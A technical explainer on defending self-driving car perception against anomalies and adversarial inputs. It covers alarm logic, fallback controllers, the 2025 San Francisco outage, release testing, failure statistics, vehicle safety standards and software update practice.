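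Counting consecutive frames treats a slight anomaly and a severe one alike. A cumulative sum adds up how far each measurement exceeds the normal level:

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ), with an alarm when Wₖ > b

D is the latest deviation from normal, ζ is an allowance for ordinary variation and b is the threshold. Suppose ζ is 0.3 and b is 1. Ordinary deviations of 0.2 keep W at zero. A single spike of 0.9 raises W to 0.6, which then falls by 0.1 with each ordinary measurement. If snow keeps the deviation at 0.7, W rises from zero to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the third measurement triggers the alarm. A higher b means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

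*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) applies this rule to errors in predicting where other vehicles will go. At a 95% detection rate, its false-positive rate was 24% on highway data, 31% in mixed urban traffic and 39% in unstructured urban traffic, compared with 57% to 78% for methods that judged each moment separately. The method needs little computation because its input is a single error value per time step, but the car can't fully score a three-second prediction until three seconds have passed. It suits gradual changes such as worsening weather better than sudden emergencies.

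*TRIM* (2026) uses the same idea inside a 3D object detector. Simple statistics of the network's internal activity predicted missed objects better when tracked over several frames than when taken from a single frame. This could help with objects that a score based on detections leaves out.

### Matching the response to the alarm

False-alarm rates of 24% or more rule out stopping at every alarm, but the car can respond in milder ways:

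| Response | When it fits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Any doubt that lasts | A few seconds |
| Widen the gap to the vehicle ahead | Poor visibility or grip | A few seconds, and other cars may cut in |
| Ignore one sensor | Other sources agree that it is wrong | Less information |
| Ask remote staff | The car has stopped, or is moving slowly, and is unsure how to proceed | A delay, or a queue if many cars ask |
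| Hand over to the driver | The car can keep driving safely until the driver is ready | Distraction, and less trust in later alarms |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The car can't safely continue its trip | A blocked road or a rear-end collision |

Slowing down gives a lot of protection for little lost time. On wet asphalt with a one-second reaction time, going from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 54 m to 37 m. If the alarm turns out to be false after ten seconds, the car has lost about two seconds. The system should return to normal speed only after the alarm has stayed off for a while, or a borderline score will make the car speed up and slow down repeatedly.

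Hard braking is much riskier. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for a phantom object, with another car 15 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, the cars collide. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the second has room to stop. A car should therefore brake gently for an unconfirmed alarm, unless the obstacle, if real, would be too close for gentle braking to avoid a collision.

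A car that ignores a sensor must drive more slowly if its remaining sensors have a shorter range. A car that loses its front camera may still detect a vehicle ahead by radar, but it can no longer read a traffic light.

Remote staff are too slow for emergencies. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a less established source, says Waymo has about 70 remote operators in the United States and the Philippines, with average delays of 150 ms and 250 ms respectively. They give the driving software suggestions but don't control the car directly. A car at 40 km/h travels almost 3 m in 250 ms, and the operator still has to understand the scene. Operators also make mistakes. The same article describes a case, reported by the US National Transportation Safety Board, in which an operator told a robotaxi to pass a school bus with its lights flashing. The car should therefore apply its own safety rules to remote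 advice too.

### A simple controller as a fallback

Engineers can't prove that a large driving network is always safe, but they can prove useful properties of a much simpler program that only brakes and follows a lane. In a Simplex architecture, the network drives most of the time, and a decision module switches to the simpler program before the car reaches a state from which that program could no longer stop it safely.

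For an obstacle straight ahead, the decision module must switch to the fallback while the obstacle is still further away than the car's stopping distance, counting the switching time as reaction time. At 50 km/h, with a 0.3-second switch and braking at 4 m/s², that distance is about 28 m. On a wet road with braking at 2.5 m/s², it is about 43 m. If the fallback's radar reliably detects stationary objects only up to 40 m away, the car has to stay below about 48 km/h on the wet road, even while the complex controller is working perfectly, because at higher speeds the fallback may not detect an obstacle in time to stop.

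A verified controller still depends on its sensors. The proof might show that the car always stops before an obstacle if the measured distance is correct to within 1 m. If the radar misses the obstacle, the proof no longer applies. The fallback needs at least the car's speed, the available grip and the free distance ahead, from sources that the failed system can't corrupt. To pull over, it also needs the positions of the lane edges and of any cyclists or vehicles alongside. The complex controller can reduce the information the fallback needs by saving a stopping path with each plan while perception still works. If perception then fails, the car can follow the saved path for a second or two, though it won't react to anyone who steps into the path.

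A fallback manoeuvre can itself cause harm. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) mentions the 2023 accident in which a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian, after which regulators revoked Cruise's permit. The robotaxi had stopped after hitting her, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but the software started the manoeuvre without detecting where she was.

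### Drivers who need more time

The distance a car covers during a handover depends on how quickly the driver reacts. Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California, but say they can reach 8 seconds when the system disengages. At 30 mph, a car travels about 12 m in 0.9 seconds and 107 m in 8 seconds.

For Level 3 lane-keeping systems, UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in ten seconds, and it has to drive that distance safely despite whatever problem caused the alarm. The median warnings in the *EvoEye* tests, 2.8 and 4.2 seconds before a crash, would be too short for such a handover but long enough for automatic braking. A handover therefore suits problems the car can predict, such as fog ahead or the end of a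 mapped area.

The driver of a Level 2 car should already be watching the road, but frequent false alarms can make even an attentive driver ignore the next alarm. At one false alarm every 83 minutes, someone who drives an hour a day hears about five a week.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

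Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon but caused few problems for the cars at first. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

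The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Somebody had to retrieve a car manually at least 63 times, which matches the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts each stop as a separate car. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

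Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The earlier average of 7,200 requests a day is only five a minute, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once, which helps explain the failure. If 70 operators each answer one request a minute and 80 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits more than four minutes. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

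Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as having a blackout. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo manager says that cars told about a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights. This removes the main cause of the queue, provided the message gets through. According to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car therefore needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. It might treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if its sensors show a clear gap, or otherwise pull out of the intersection and park.

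### Stopped, but not safe

A minimal risk condition has to stay safe until help arrives, which may take hours. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The software should therefore account for remaining charge when planning a fallback, and send a car to park while it has enough charge to get there.

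Some stops have a local cause. In March 2026, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, robotaxis repeatedly got stuck while turning right at the same intersection. Neither the reporters nor the residents knew why. A fleet operator can detect such a pattern by counting stops at each location, and can route other cars around a location after the second or third stop there. This needs no extra computing in the car.

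Cars can also keep driving when they should slow down or stop. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic. California had banned them from freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a robotaxi tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A monitor for unusual images might not have helped, because police cars and slow traffic are each familiar, and the car needed to recognise what they meant together.

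### Alarms that someone triggers on purpose

Anyone who knows what makes a driverless car stop can block a road with one. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no knowledge of the cars' neural networks. If a single unfamiliar image were enough to stop a car, a printed pattern or a bright light aimed at a camera could have the same effect. An attacker could also trigger many minor alarms to keep remote staff busy or teach drivers to ignore warnings.

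Raising the threshold would make these attacks harder, but it would also suppress real alarms. A better approach is to limit what each kind of alarm can make the car do. An unfamiliar image alone could slow the car, but stopping in a live lane would require an obstacle confirmed by radar or a failure that leaves the car unable to drive. The cone would still stop the car because it physically blocks the sensors, and the car would have to wait for somebody to remove it.

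## Testing, approving and updating the defence stack

The layers of a defence stack depend on each other, so an assessor has to test each defence alone, test the whole stack in a vehicle, and repeat much of this work whenever the manufacturer changes the software. For example, a rule that lets an unfamiliar image slow a car but not stop it is safe only if the radar, planner and brakes respond as the rule's designers expected. Similarly, a filter can pass its own tests and still cause errors in the tracker that receives its output.

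### Eight tests before release

The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so most bad designs should fail before track testing. The limits are examples. A manufacturer should write down its own limits before testing begins, because a team that has seen the results may be tempted to adjust the limits to fit.

| Test | What the team does | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | Runs the detector on untampered images with every defence on, and counts results by class and weather | The stack finds over 1% fewer pedestrians, vehicles, signs or lights than the bare detector, or reports more phantom objects in the car's path |
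| 2. Known attacks | Prints published patches, photographs them with the production camera, and adds simulated weather and sensor spoofing | An attack hides an object until the car can no longer stop, or works better with the defence on than off |
| 3. Adaptive attacks | Gives a separate team full access to the stack and several weeks to defeat it | The team finds a repeatable attack with a dangerous effect, or its attacks are weaker than the published ones |
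| 4. Latency on the target computer | Runs all the car's software at once, in crowded scenes and at the highest permitted temperature | A result arrives after its deadline and the planned response doesn't follow |
| 5. Closed-loop simulation | Drives thousands of varied scenes, with and without attacks | The defended car has a collision or misses a stop that the undefended car avoids, or its failure rate could exceed the limit |
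| 6. Hardware in the loop | Feeds simulated or recorded sensor data to the production computer, then disconnects cameras and corrupts data | The software crashes, or an alarm doesn't produce the right response |
| 7. Closed track | Drives a real car towards printed patterns, dummies and water spray | The car touches a dummy, or its stopping distance clearly differs from the simulator's prediction |
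| 8. Silent operation | Runs the new software in ordinary cars without letting it control them | It raises more false alarms than drivers or remote staff can handle, or misses a hazard to which the driver reacted |

The version of gradient smoothing that Wu and colleagues tested would fail the first test because it made the detector miss too many objects in clean images. A quick timing check at the start is also worthwhile because it can save weeks of attacking a defence that is far too slow for the car.

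The main risk in the third test is using attacks that are too weak. Mohan and colleagues attacked three kinds of path-prediction model with almost the same error on clean data. A single-step attack moved the predicted end point by 1.8 to 2.9 m. A ten-step attack with the same limit on the size of the input change often moved it by more than 5 m. A tester who used only the single-step attack would have seriously underestimated the danger. An adaptive attack that does worse than a published one is probably badly designed, and testers need to improve it before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

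In silent operation, also called shadow mode, a human or the old software drives while the new software processes the same live data. Mohan and colleagues ran their models this way in an Audi. This is a low-risk way to count false alarms on real roads, but it can't show what would have happened after the new software acted. If the new software would have braked and the driver didn't, the data recorded after that moment only show what happened without braking.

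### What 72 perturbations did to a real car

In July 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues, whose retrained model coped with real glare and raindrops, reported the effects of the same disturbances at several levels of testing. They used 72 perturbations, which are changes a program makes to sensor data, such as adding blur or fog or removing laser points. The paper describes 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, but gives the camera total as 42 in its results.

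The researchers first applied each perturbation to a 128-second recording and measured how the output changed. They then timed the perturbations on the test car's computer. Finally, they added the perturbations to live sensor data while a full-size Volkswagen drove itself at 20 km/h along a street with parked cars and no lane markings. They began each road test at the strongest setting and tried weaker ones only if the car failed.

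The camera images went to a small end-to-end network that steers the car, while the lidar scans went to a modular system that finds objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. The lidar results are therefore better evidence about planning with imperfect detections than about deep learning.

#### Which perturbations ran in real time

A camera perturbation had to finish within 33 ms and a lidar one within 200 ms, roughly the time before the next image or scan. Five of the 42 camera perturbations and six of the 31 lidar perturbations exceeded their limits on average, and 11 of the lidar perturbations did in the worst case. Two detailed snow simulations took about 22 and 36 seconds per scan, while a simplified version took less than 2 ms. The simplified versions of rain and fog removed more detections than the detailed ones, so a tester doesn't always need accurate physics to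 make a test demanding.

These times cover adding the effects, not running a defence. They come from a computer with an RTX 5080, a powerful desktop graphics card, so a production car's computer could take much longer.

#### Mild on a recording, dangerous on the road

For the camera model, the offline measure was the average squared error in steering compared with the unaltered recording. For lidar, it was the share of detections that remained. The table shows why neither measure reliably predicted how the vehicle drove.

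| Perturbation | Average effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: high-pass filter | Error of 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route |
| Camera: pixelation | Error of 0.10 | Steered too sharply after 72% |
| Camera: JPEG compression | Error of 0.35 | Steered too sharply at the three strongest settings |
| Camera: raindrops | Error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the strongest setting |
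| Lidar: thinning, first method | 97% of detections kept | Collided at two of three strengths |
| Lidar: thinning, second method | 74% of detections kept | Completed the route at the strongest setting |
| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three strengths |

Of the perturbations that ran fast enough, 15 of 37 for camera and 16 of 20 for lidar caused at least one failure. Offline error and failure rate were only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.56 for camera and 0.40 for lidar (1 would mean identical rankings). None of the five camera settings with the largest offline errors was among the five with the highest failure rates on the road.

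Averages hide brief errors. All but one of the camera perturbations caused at least one momentary steering error of about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. In the lidar runs that didn't fail, the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m, but some vehicles disappeared from its detections for a few frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this flicker kept the planner from settling on a path, and that even a short gap could cause a collision. Testers should therefore record the longest run of missed frames for each object as well as the average.

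The study's 119 road runs allowed about one run per perturbation and strength, so some individual results may be due to chance. Two camera effects, lightning and zigzag lines, had caused their largest offline errors at medium strength, but the team tested them on the road only at the strongest setting, where the car passed.

Delay may also have affected some lidar results. Two kinds of noise around individual objects took over 100 ms per scan to add, and both caused collisions at every strength. The car travels about 0.6 m in that time, so outdated scans could have contributed to the collisions. Delay alone can't explain them, because another slow perturbation, which cut out parts of the scan, caused no failures. A run with the same delay but unaltered scans would show how much the delay matters.

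### What a clean result proves

A defence that never fails in testing can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A car that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 30 runs in which stickers never made a simulated car cross the stop line give a bound of 9.5%, and the retrained Volkswagen model's 12 runs without a failure in difficult conditions give 22%.

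One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the team changes the software to fix the fault, it has to restart the count at zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

#### Why repeated runs count for less

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Ten runs past the same sign, in the same light and at the same speed, tend to succeed or fail together. A simulator that repeats a scene with identical settings may give the same result every time, in which case 300 runs provide no more evidence than one.

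Statisticians often estimate the loss with

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

where m is the number of runs per scene and r is the correlation between results in the same scene. Suppose a team runs ten scenes 30 times each. If r is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound is roughly 14% instead of 1%. If r is 1, they are worth ten, and the bound is 26%. The same 300 runs would provide much more evidence if the team spread them over 300 different scenes.

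The Volkswagen's failures clustered in the same way. With altered camera images, it tended to fail at five places along the street, including a turn midway. Driving that street again would mostly retest those places.

Even 300 different scenes support a claim only about the kinds of scene the team sampled, so trials in dry weather give no bound for snow. The method also doesn't work for adaptive attackers, who search for the worst scene instead of meeting scenes at random. For them, the team should report what the attackers knew, how long they searched and the most harmful attack they found.

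Testing alone can't establish very low crash rates before release. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one fatal crash in 100 million miles, a manufacturer would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has reported 170 million driverless miles, spread across many versions of its software.

### Testing the layers together

Two defences that each miss 10% of attacks might seem to miss only 1% together. That is true only if their failures are independent:

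P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If both have the same weakness, the second factor could be close to 1, and the pair would still miss almost 10%. Gradient smoothing and Jedi both look for busy texture, and neither helped against the smooth version of SysAdv. To find such overlaps, the team should run every attack against every defence and record which attacks each defence misses, not just the totals. A radar that catches half of the attacks the camera filter misses may be worth more than a second filter that catches 90% of the attacks the first one already stops.

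One defence can also trigger another. Suppose glare hides a stop sign for three frames. AdROD's on-demand mode activates its ensemble, results from the side cameras arrive late, a timing monitor raises an alarm, and the car slows down in fast traffic. Each part worked as intended, and testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. A tester can look for such chains by triggering one alarm at a time and recording what happens in the next few seconds.

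A filter can also disturb the driving model directly, as JPEG compression did in the Volkswagen tests.

Five defences give 32 combinations of on and off, but 12 of these cover the most useful comparisons: all on, all off, each defence alone, and the full stack with each defence removed in turn. If removing a filter doesn't change any test result, the manufacturer can leave it out and use the computing time for something else. If removing it improves the results, it is interfering with another defence. The adaptive attackers should then attack the complete stack, because an attack that one defence stops may still overload or mislead another.

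### What the standards ask of a neural network

A manufacturer must turn these results into evidence that an authority or independent assessor will accept. UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both are binding in countries that apply them, including EU members. Four standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them: ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity engineering, ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 on autonomous products. Carmakers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to help show that they comply with Regulation 155.

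| Document | Main requirement | Bearing on machine-learning robustness | What the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | An approved system for managing cyber risks, and a risk assessment for each vehicle type | Attacks on perception can form part of the assessment, but there is no set test for patches | Which attacks to test and which remaining risks to accept |
| UN Regulation 156 | An approved system for managing updates, with records of the software in each vehicle type | A retrained model is a software change that may need new approval | How to test the retrained model |
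| ISO/SAE 21434 | Threat analysis and security work throughout the vehicle's life | The analysis can cover poisoned data and stolen models, but there is no robustness score | The list of threats, their ratings and the defences |
| ISO 21448 | A search for hazards caused by performance limits or foreseeable misuse | It covers glare, fog and unfamiliar scenes, but not deliberate attacks | The scenes to test and the acceptable failure rate |
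| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements and evidence for AI components and their data | It treats robustness as one of the properties to specify and check | The measures and pass marks |
| UL 4600 | A safety case and an independent assessment of it | The safety case has to cover the training data and limits of learned components | The design, tests and pass marks |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim might be that stickers on stop signs don't raise the rate of missed stops above a stated limit. The evidence would include results from the adaptive attacks, the closed-loop tests and the tests of sign memory. The safety case should also list its assumptions, such as a maximum speed, because a later update could make one of them false.

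Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both emphasise how a model's errors lead to system failures, so a manufacturer that follows them can't rely on mAP alone. But neither standard sets a threshold that a detector must meet, so two companies could follow the same standard and accept very different attack success rates.

Teams that follow the safety and cybersecurity standards can also overlook a sticker placed on a road sign to mislead the car. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and a cybersecurity team may consider only attacks on the vehicle's own electronics. The simplest solution is to make one team responsible for every misleading input, whatever its cause, and to include that team's results in both the safety and the security evidence.

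### The rules on automated driving

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum voted twice on identical rules because two treaties cover different groups of countries. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual acceptance of approvals.

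Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was still a draft in November 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The rules don't cover assisted driving, so a Level 2 car needs approval under other regulations.

WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and simulators that meet credibility criteria. It must monitor its vehicles after release and equip them to record safety data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules rely on a safety case instead of one fixed performance figure. The manufacturer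 therefore has to choose how to show that its networks withstand adversarial patches or fog. Officials are preparing guidance on suitable evidence, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

In the EU, a fully automated vehicle needs type approval, meaning that an authority checks the design before sale. The requirements are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, whose current version dates from March 2026. The EU's AI Act is more explicit about machine learning and requires high-risk AI systems to have protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples where appropriate. These duties don't apply directly to cars that need type approval, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

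US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. No federal vehicle standard tests how well a neural network resists attacks or bad weather. The United States is expected to begin adopting all or part of the global rules after voting for them, but it can decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

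NHTSA's latest proposal, from October 2026, deals with lamps and manual controls (Land Line, *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*). The agency also plans to ask for comments on ways to assess automated driving. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a workshop on 1 and 2 December about exemptions and guidance.

China is preparing a mandatory national standard, which will build on the global rules and add more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that officials had finished the draft and begun the approval process by June 2026. The draft includes standard test scenarios, which could make results from different manufacturers easier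 to compare. They would test robustness to attacks only if they included patches or spoofed sensors.

Regulators would find it hard to add a pass mark for resisting attacks today. *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025) lists standard benchmarks and certified guarantees among the gaps in current research. A fixed set of adversarial patches would also soon become outdated, because manufacturers could train their detectors on those patches. A better rule might require adaptive attacks by an independent team and specify the team's access and working time.

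### From a failure on the road to a new release

#### Recording and reproducing the failure

A useful log contains the sensor data from a few seconds before and after an event, each defence's output, the processing times and the exact software version. Ten seconds of compressed video from eight cameras takes up about 50 MB at 5 megabits a second per camera. If a million cars each raised five alarms a week and uploaded the video every time, they would send 250 TB a week. The cars can instead send short summaries and keep the video for a few days, so engineers can request the clips they need.

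The car should save data when a defence raises an alarm, when the driver brakes hard or takes over, and at a few random moments. Data saved only after alarms would leave out the failures that no defence detected. Images of the scene matter most in a suspected attack, because a sticker used to fool the car may soon be gone.

Engineers then replay the data on the same kind of computer with the same software. If the failure doesn't recur, it may have depended on timing, so they should replay the data again with the computer fully loaded. To find out whether a pattern caused the system to miss a sign, they can edit the pattern out of the images and check whether the system then detects the sign. A recording doesn't change when the car steers or brakes differently, so they also have to rebuild the scene in a simulator.

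#### Retraining and retesting

The engineers vary the rebuilt scene by changing the light, distance and background. They use some variants for retraining and keep others for testing, because a model might memorise the scenes it trained on.

A retrained network is a new version of the system, even if the rest of the code stays the same. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, regulated safety systems don't keep learning on the road, and each retrained version needs validation and a controlled update under Regulation 156. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates to AI functions not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

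The retest should include every earlier failure as well as the latest one. Suppose the old model failed in 50 of 1,000 test scenes, and the new model fixes 40 of those but fails in 15 scenes that the old one handled. The total falls from 50 failures to 25, but the release should still be delayed if one of the 15 involves a pedestrian. Old adversarial patches may also stop working just because the weights have changed, so the retest needs new patches designed against the new model.

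#### Releasing in stages

The manufacturer can release an update to 0.1% of the fleet first, then to 1%, 10% and finally all cars. The first group should include different climates, road types and computers. If it contains 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, they will drive 7,000 hours in a week. At one false alarm every 83 minutes, they will produce about 5,000, enough to detect even a modest increase. But a week without a serious failure shows only that such failures happen less than about once every 2,300 hours, so staged release won't reliably catch rarer ones.

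The manufacturer should decide in advance what will stop the rollout and what will count as a successful fix. After Waymo's school-bus update, a useful criterion would have been the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses, not the number of cars updated.

#### Going back to the old version

Each car should keep the previous version in separate storage so that it can restore that version without a long download. Regulation 156 requires a car to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails. The car should switch versions only while parked. It has to restore the model, thresholds and filters together, because an old detector may not work with settings tuned for the new one.

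Rolling back conflicts with the security rule that a car should reject old models, even correctly signed ones. The manufacturer can solve this by signing the old model again under a new version number, which an attacker without the secret key can't do. If the old model also has a dangerous weakness, the manufacturer has to limit the feature's speed, restrict the roads it can be used on or switch it off until there is a fix.

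#### Several computers in one fleet

A manufacturer with three generations of computer, two camera models, and cars with and without radar has 12 hardware combinations. During a staged release with two software versions, it has 24 combinations to test. Running 300 independent closed-loop trials on each takes 7,200 in total, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a track. Track tests can concentrate on the combinations that did worst in simulation and on the slowest computer. The manufacturer can't assume newer hardware is safer in every respect, because a model compressed for a new chip can respond differently to the same adversarial patch.

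Suppose the older cars have a computer as fast as the Xavier and the newer ones have one four times as fast. A retrained Segment-and-Complete takes about 84 ms per image on the older cars and 21 ms on the newer ones. The newer cars can filter every front-camera image. The older cars can't within a 100 ms cycle if they also have to process images from several other cameras, but they could run the filter only when a tracked sign vanishes. Each version needs its own latency tests, attack results and speed limit, and the safety case has to state which cars it covers.

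An attacker can also buy an older used car, extract its model and design patches on it. These patches may work on newer cars whose models were trained on similar data, so the adaptive attack team should try patches designed on every older model still in use. When an older car's computer can no longer run a defence the car needs, the manufacturer has to replace the computer or restrict the car's automated driving.
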